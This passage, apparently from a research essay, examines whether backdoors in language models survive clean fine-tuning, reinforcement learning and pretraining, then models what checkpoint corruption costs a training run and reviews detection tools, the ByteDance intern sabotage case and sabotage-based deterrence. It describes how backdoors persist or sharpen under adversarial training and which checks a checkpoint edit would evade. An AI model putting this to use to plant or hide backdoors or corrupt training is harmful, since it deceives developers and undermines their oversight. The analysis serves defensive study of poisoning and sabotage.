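Fine-tuning did nearly all of the weakening, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. The difference may come from the training settings rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The peak learning rate in reinforcement learning was a hundredth of that in fine-tuning, and there were a twentieth as many steps. Summed over all steps, the learning rates in reinforcement learning therefore come to at most one two-thousandth of those in fine-tuning, so the weights had much less opportunity to move. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which Zhan and colleagues cite,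 also found that reinforcement learning improved agents at their tasks and left backdoors essentially unchanged.

Another 3,100 fine-tuning updates on the same clean examples also did little, lowering the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20 to 17 percent. Training on new examples then reduced it to 2 percent. The model had probably learned the old examples so well that they barely changed its weights any further. But the new examples were also failed attempts at the tasks, whereas the old ones were successful, so novelty may not be the whole explanation. If novelty is the reason, continued pretraining should remove backdoors better than repeated fine-tuning, because most of its text is new to the model.

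### Whether clean training can strengthen a backdoor

A backdoor can persist without compounding, which would require it to grow stronger without new poisoned data. Several studies report that backdoor success rates rose during clean training, but none shows sustained growth.

The largest rise occurred in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. The backdoor's success rate was low right after pretraining, but in the 4-billion-parameter model with the first type of trigger, it reached 92.0 percent after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which allowed an association from pretraining to affect its responses. The rate barely changed in the later stages, at 91.3 and then 92.7 percent. Clean training made the backdoor usable, but this doesn't show that it strengthened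 the underlying association.

The distinction may matter little in practice to a developer, because the backdoor would have looked weak in a test of the pretrained checkpoint, and the danger became apparent only after more training on clean data.

Reinforcement learning produced smaller increases. Zhan and colleagues report 17 before-and-after comparisons across different models, backdoors and test conditions. The backdoor's success rate rose in nine, fell by one point in three and stayed the same in five. Most of the increases were only a few points, and each rate came from 100 prompts, so chance could explain even an increase from 6 to 12 percent. The largest increase, from 51 to 70 percent, is harder to attribute to chance, but it came from an earlier experiment in which some of the data for different stages overlapped. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know what caused the increases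 or whether they are reproducible.

The attack's success rate may have risen because the agents became more competent. An agent has to write a valid command for the attack to succeed, so general improvement could raise the rate without strengthening the link between trigger and behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues considered the same explanation, as well as chance, for a slight increase in one of their tests.

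Fine-tuning on new tasks can also partly restore a backdoor. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the success rate of a backdoor of intermediate durability fell from 100 to 4 percent in one model during the clean-up, then rose to 17 percent during training on other tasks. The clean-up had evidently reduced the success rate more than it weakened the underlying association. Some unlearned knowledge similarly becomes accessible again during later training.

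A backdoor can also become harder to notice as it weakens. Just after the poisoning, the Pythia model that Souly and colleagues trained sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining soon stopped most of these mistaken switches, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Hubinger and colleagues also found that searching for prompts that provoked bad behaviour, then training a model against that behaviour, could teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

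Success rates are a poor measure of whether clean training weakens or strengthens a backdoor. They can stay at 100 percent while the backdoor weakens, or jump when a small change makes the implanted response the most likely one. Researchers could instead record the probability of that response at regular intervals during clean training. According to the formula from Zhan and colleagues, clean training could in principle raise this probability, and so strengthen the backdoor, if the clean and backdoor gradients point in partly the same direction.

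### Harm from junk data

Bad data can also make a model worse in general, without any trigger. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025) tested this by continuing to train four finished language models on posts from the social network X, with varying shares of junk. One set of experiments defined junk as short, popular posts. When its share rose from zero to 100 percent, accuracy on a science reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2 percent, and a score for finding information in long texts fell from 84.4 to 52.3 percent.

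The researchers then tried to repair the models with more training on instructions paired with good answers, and with more training on clean text. Both improved performance, but neither restored it to the level of models trained without junk. They concluded that the junk had changed how the models represent information, and had not just adapted them to a different style of writing.

This is limited evidence of permanent damage, because the models were small and already fully trained, and in the worst case they then trained only on junk for a while. A pretraining run mixes poor text with much more text of better quality, and the model would have far more training left in which to recover. The experiment does show that early improvement can be misleading, since a model retrained on clean data can improve without returning to its former level.

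Zhan and colleagues' agents suffered a similar loss. Their 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of a set of software problems before it was trained on the backdoor examples and 6.7 percent afterward. The score then fell to 5.3 percent after fine-tuning on 5,000 successful solutions and to 4.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Without an undamaged model that went through the same later training, it is impossible to tell whether the damage resisted repair or the later training was itself harmful to a model this capable.

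A comparison by Souly and colleagues shows why such a control is necessary. Their poisoned Llama model answered 75 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, down from 95 percent for the original model. But a model fine-tuned on the same number of unpoisoned examples scored only 50 percent, so the drop is not evidence that the poison did harm. Scores fell partly because the fine-tuned models no longer answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. Training that includes this format could probably fix that problem quickly, since the models may not have lost any knowledge.

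False facts should be easier to correct than hidden behaviours if the remaining data includes true statements on the same subject. A model that has learned that California is larger than Texas has a higher loss on each text that gives their correct areas, which provides an error signal for training. Zhang and colleagues found that the false beliefs they implanted survived post-training, but they did not test whether further pretraining on accurate text would remove them. A false claim about an obscure subject might last much longer, because few later texts would contradict it.

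### What a checkpoint in the middle of a run would face

Most of these experiments used small or finished models and brief clean training, whereas a large pretraining run can cover trillions of tokens. If an intruder tampered with a checkpoint halfway through a run of 10 trillion tokens, the model would then train on another 5 trillion. That is roughly 800 times the 6 billion or so tokens covered by the 3,000 clean steps in the Pythia experiment. No published result shows whether even a backdoor optimized to last would survive that much further training.

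Training that continues from the middle of a run may remove more of a backdoor than the experiments did, because the learning rate is still fairly high, most of the text is new, and weight decay gradually replaces old weights with newer updates. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in normal text, the model will also see it followed by ordinary continuations, which supply the missing error signal. But if the trigger never appears, the backdoor gets no such correction, however long the run lasts. Some of the weights that carry the backdoor may also support useful skills, in which case training would tend to preserve them.

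An intruder with access to the checkpoint file could plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of the training data. Cui and colleagues tested one such method on three models. Its success rates were 69, 53 and 49 percent before the clean-up and 48, 54 and 53 percent after it. These figures are not good evidence of whether the edit lasted, even in the two models where the rate did not fall, because the backdoor may have aimed to produce one of the two normal answers, positive or negative, which an unaltered model would give about half the time.

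Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to large pretraining runs and check at the end which still work. To learn about damaged checkpoints, a developer could add one halfway through a run and measure it at every later checkpoint. This would show whether the slow decline in the Pythia experiment continues over trillions of tokens or levels off. The test would be less informative about backdoors hardened by an attacker, because a harmless test backdoor would probably be the simple kind that fades most easily.

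## What corruption costs beyond the lost steps

Engineers who find that a checkpoint is damaged can go back to a clean copy and lose all the training since the damage began, or keep training and accept whatever damage that fails to repair. Deleting a rival's newest checkpoint may set them back an hour or two, so corruption can easily do more harm. How much more depends mainly on how long the damage goes unnoticed, whether a clean copy survives and whether the engineers can still trust the model.

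### Comparing deletion with corruption

Deleting a checkpoint does little harm while the run continues, because the processors still hold the current state in memory and will soon save it again. It costs training time only if the run also stops. The engineers then restart from the newest surviving backup. If $b$ is the training time since that backup and $r$ is the time a restart takes, the delay is

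$$C_{\text{deletion}} = b + r$$

Corruption leaves the engineers a choice, and if they know what has happened they will take the cheaper option:

$$C_{\text{corruption}} = \min(d+g+r,\; s+R)$$

The left-hand option is to roll back, which means losing the training since the last clean checkpoint ($d$) and the time that training is paused while the engineers look for the cause and a clean copy ($g$), then restarting. The right-hand option is to keep training, which means accepting the lasting setback ($s$) and the expected delay from problems that emerge later ($R$). Either way, the engineers also have to stop whatever caused the damage, or it will happen again.

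The formula gives a maximum delay because the engineers can always restart the run from the beginning: the data, code and processors are still intact. Once found, a single act of corruption delays the run by at most the time already spent training, plus the time needed for diagnosis and a restart.

### A 100-day run

Suppose a run takes 100 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. An intruder damages the weights on day 40, and the engineers find out on day 50. Tests suggest the damage has set the run back by one day and the setback is no longer growing. Ignoring the time needed for diagnosis and the restart, rolling back to day 40 would delay the finish by ten days, while continuing to train would delay it by one, so the engineers should continue.

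If the intruder had instead deleted the newest checkpoint on day 50 and stopped the run, the engineers would have restarted from the previous one and lost an hour and a half of training on average, and two hours at most. Recovering from the corruption takes 16 times as much training as recovering from the deletion would, even though the engineers choose the response that requires less.

One day is a pessimistic assumption for random faults. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a normal training step at Meta takes about 20 seconds, so a day has about 4,300 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues estimated that each damaging fault sets a run back 30 to 40 steps, so it would take more than a hundred such faults to lose a day.

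The example so far leaves out the risk that the engineers have misjudged the damage. Suppose the finished model has a probability $p$ of being unusable. If it is unusable, the engineers would discover this on day 101, return to the checkpoint from day 40 and finish on day 161. The expected delay from continuing to train is then $1+60p$ days, which is longer than the ten-day delay from a rollback if $p$ is above 15 percent.

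Continuing to train is safer if the engineers test the model earlier. A test on day 60 that reliably revealed an unusable model would reduce the loss from 61 days to 20. Continuing is then the better choice unless the risk of an unusable model is above 47 percent. But if the engineers do roll back, they lose an extra day for every day they waited.

### When the answer changes

The operator may have no clean checkpoint left. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a checkpoint often takes up terabytes, so storing all 2,400 from a 100-day run would take petabytes. Suppose the operator keeps only those from the last five days. On day 50, the oldest dates from day 45 and already contains the damage. The only clean option is to start again, which loses 50 days of training, the same as if the intruder had deleted every copy. Continuing to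 train still loses one day, and it remains the better choice unless the risk of an unusable model is above 49 percent.

Keeping one checkpoint a week would prevent most of this loss. The engineers could then return to day 35 and lose 15 days instead of 50, but they would have to store about 14 extra copies over the whole run.

If nobody finds the damage, the run finishes on day 100 with a model that is one day of training behind, or 1 percent of the run, which its developer may never notice. In this example, missing the damage loses less time than an unnecessary rollback would. It loses far more if the damage compounds. If the setback is one day on day 50 and doubles every ten days, the finished model would be 32 days behind, whereas engineers who recognized the pattern on day 50 could have limited the delay to ten days.

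A dormant change, such as a backdoor, does not set back the loss, so a normal loss cannot rule one out, and backdoors designed to persist can survive a good deal of later training. When a developer suspects such a change, the decision to roll back therefore depends on the chance that it will eventually discard the model because it cannot trust it. If the intrusion certainly happened on day 40, a rollback is worthwhile when that chance is above 17 percent.

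If the engineers cannot tell when the intrusion happened, they cannot be sure that any checkpoint is clean. Starting again sets them back 50 days, even if the intruder changed nothing. The table summarizes the delays, again excluding diagnosis and restart times.

| Situation on day 50 | Roll back or start again | Train on |
|---|---|---|
| Newest checkpoint deleted and run stopped | 1.5 hours on average | Not possible |
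| Damage since day 40, clean copy kept | 10 days | 1 day |
| Damage since day 40, clean copies overwritten | 50 days | 1 day |
| Damage since day 40, never found | Not considered | 1 day |
| Damage since day 40, compounding | 10 days | 32 days |
| Dormant change suspected since day 40 | 10 days | None, or 60 days if the developer discards the finished model |
| Dormant change suspected, date unknown | 50 days | None, or 100 days if the developer discards the finished model |

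### Restart and diagnosis times

Restarting a large run takes minutes. Wan and colleagues say that recovery at ByteDance often takes more than ten minutes with about 10,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues measured up to ten minutes with about 100,000 GPUs at Meta. Better software can shorten this. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteDance's system cut the time to resume after a code change from almost 13 minutes to about one. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a measured recovery time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs, including 53 seconds spent repeating lost training.

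Developers have worked hard on fast restarts because large clusters fail often. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stopped the whole run for ten minutes, the cluster would spend only 44 percent of its time training. ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. During a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, it kept productive training time as high as 97 percent. At that rate, interruptions would take up nearly three days of the run, and a one-day setback from corruption would add about a third to that.

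Frequent checkpoints reduce the training progress lost to deletion and ordinary crashes, but they don't help against damage that nobody has noticed. If the damage occurred ten days ago, every checkpoint since then contains it, however often the run saves.

Finding the cause can take far longer than restarting. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of failures that engineers on another production platform had escalated because they were hard to solve. The next table compares that study's figures with those from ByteDance and Meta.

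| Where | Problem | Time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Failures with a clear error message | 2 to 15 minutes |
| ByteDance | A run that hung without an error message | More than 1.5 hours |
| ByteDance | A GPU that silently miscalculated | More than 8 hours of stress tests |
| Meta | 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent data corruption | Several hours to multiple days |
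| Another production platform | Escalated failures | 34.7 hours on average |

Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Even with a change that extreme, engineers had to work out which machine held those weights and then test it, and a subtle change would give them much less evidence.

Training can resume before the investigation is finished. When ByteDance's software cannot identify the faulty machine, it removes a group of machines, typically eight, of which only one or two are faulty. The run continues on spares, and engineers test the removed machines later. So the standstill in the formula can be much shorter than the times in the table.

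Rolling back works less well if the tests miss the faulty machine. Wan and colleagues report that a standard Nvidia diagnostic tool finds only 70 percent of such machines in ByteDance's clusters. If each ten-day rollback has a 30 percent chance of leaving the faulty machine in place, and the damage recurs and goes unnoticed for another ten days each time, the expected loss rises from 10 days of training to about 14.

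If the damage was sabotage, new machines will not keep out an intruder who has a stolen password or has altered the training software. The engineers would have to shut the intruder out before either option was safe, and none of these reports measures how long that takes.

### How long damage can stay hidden

The delay before detection is usually the largest source of loss in a rollback. Wang (2026) explains in *SCOUT* that silent data corruption can enter several recent checkpoints before anyone notices. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, does not reveal the corruption if the values were already wrong in memory, because it only confirms that the stored file matches them. Restarting from the newest checkpoint can then bring the damage back, while restarting from a much older one to be safe discards good work.

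SCOUT reduces this uncertainty by checking the hardware during training. Large runs keep several copies of each part of the model on different machines. At regular intervals, the software gives these machines the same input, has them repeat part of a training step, and compares short codes calculated from their results. If one machine's code differs from the rest, that machine is probably faulty. Wang estimates that checking one layer every 20 steps with three versions of the input would slow a 50-layer model by about 0.3 percent.

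The software also uses the results to decide which checkpoints to trust. In mixture-of-experts models, one check covers only some of the possible calculations, so a checkpoint counts as verified only once a complete round of checks has been done both before and after it was saved. If a round took 1,000 steps of 20 seconds each, the newest verified checkpoint would be between 5.6 and 11 hours old. In the 100-day example, the rollback would then be less than half a day instead of ten days, if the checks caught the fault promptly.

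Wang tested SCOUT with simulated faults on 16 GPUs, and it located all 344 errors in the main series of numerical tests. He cautions that this does not show how many real hardware faults it would catch. SCOUT also cannot detect an error that most of the machines share. It would probably miss an intruder's edit to a checkpoint file, because every machine would load the same altered weights and their results would agree.

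Wen and colleagues describe a check that could reveal such an edit. Plumbline, a system used at Amazon, compares the state after loading a checkpoint with the state immediately after saving it, bit by bit. It is meant to catch software errors, but it would also detect a change made to the file between saving and loading. It would not detect damage that occurred before the save, so a developer would also need a check like SCOUT, which looks for that damage. Neither offers much protection against an intruder who can also alter the checking software.

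Software errors can also easily escape notice. Wen and colleagues used Plumbline to examine five recently released models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning the run continued without an error message and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed their convergence checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end.

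In one case, the software loaded part of a 20-billion-parameter model in the wrong arrangement. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell steadily and the run passed. An engineer who knew what loss to expect would have spotted the error immediately. Other errors were harder to see. In one run, the loss looked normal even though rounding cancelled 92 percent of the weight updates in a sample.

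In another error, which closely resembles a damaged checkpoint, the optimizer lost its step count when a run restarted. The run's loss then differed by up to 3.7 percent from that of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 percent. Comparing the runs made the error obvious, but an operator with only one run can't make that comparison.

These were accidental errors in runs that continued training existing models, and the convergence checks lasted only about 100 steps on each main dataset. We can't infer from these results how long an error would last in a months-long run monitored by experienced engineers. The results do show that a falling loss is weak evidence of a healthy run. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems.

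Once engineers have found the damage, they still have to work out when it began. This is quick if a test reveals the damage and the old checkpoints still exist. Ten days of hourly checkpoints make 240 copies, and engineers can find the last clean one with about eight tests by testing the middle copy and repeatedly halving the remaining range. If no test reveals the damage, as with a backdoor whose trigger they do not know, they have to rely on access records to determine when the intruder got in.

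### The ByteDance intern case

Insiders may be able to tamper with training more easily than a foreign state. In October 2024, Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* reported that ByteDance had confirmed dismissing an intern for allegedly interfering with the training of AI models. The headline put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance dismissed rumours that the incident had cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

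ByteDance sued the former intern the following month. The company said he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It said this disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect official projects or other business. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the allegation more broadly, as a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training large language models.

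ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) from a former intern for its losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024). Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that a Beijing district court accepted the case. ByteDance declined to comment when the lawsuit became public, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024).

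In December 2024, while the lawsuit was pending, a paper on image generation with the former intern as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Yicai Global reported. This coverage predates any ruling, so it contains the company's claims and not a court's findings.

The dates are a better guide to how much training time the project lost than the sum ByteDance demanded. If the tampering began in June and the dismissal came in August, at least a month passed between them, although the company may have discovered the problem earlier. If corruption went undetected for a month in a large pretraining run, a rollback would lose three times as much training time as in the 100-day example.

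### Whether the delay could deter a rival

The size of these delays matters for a proposal about relations between great powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may soon deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers them. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and names cyberattacks as one of the means that states already have.

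Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. They argue that cyberattacks alone may not stop development, and that a state can rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. They do not estimate how long sabotage would delay development. If a checkpoint were corrupted, moving would help only if the engineers had a clean one to take with them.

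Wildeford and Delaney describe China as about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. By the rough numbers in the worked example, a state would need 18 acts of corruption that each caused a ten-day delay, or 180 that each caused a one-day delay, to cancel a 180-day lead. Even if the victim discovered the corruption only at the end of a 100-day run and lost the whole run, the state would have to do this twice. Each discovery would also give the victim a reason to keep more checkpoints and test them more often, which would shorten later delays.

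Corruption alone therefore looks like a weak way to hold back a rival for long, unless the attacker keeps its access and can damage each new attempt. The proposal does not depend on this one method. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks among the options. But it also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attacks alone and would be dangerously unstable. If corruption caused only small delays, that would push states toward relying on this threat.

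Two replies beneath the critics' essay defend the proposal. In one, a commenter writing as a member of the team behind it says that the most threatening kind of project would use thousands of AI systems to automate AI research. Such a project would probably take months, so rivals would have time to notice and disrupt it. An attacker would also have time for repeated attempts, though the longer timeline does not by itself make a ten-day delay more valuable.

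According to the other reply, a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability if AI development speeds up. If research moved ten times as fast, a ten-day standstill would set it back as much as a 100-day standstill would at the present pace. But faster research might also shorten training runs, which would reduce the maximum training time that a single act of corruption could destroy.

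Distrust causes the longest delays in the example. A false claim of sabotage could also cause distrust, as in Delaney's scenario of an invented backdoor. Good access records and verified old checkpoints would limit the loss in both cases.
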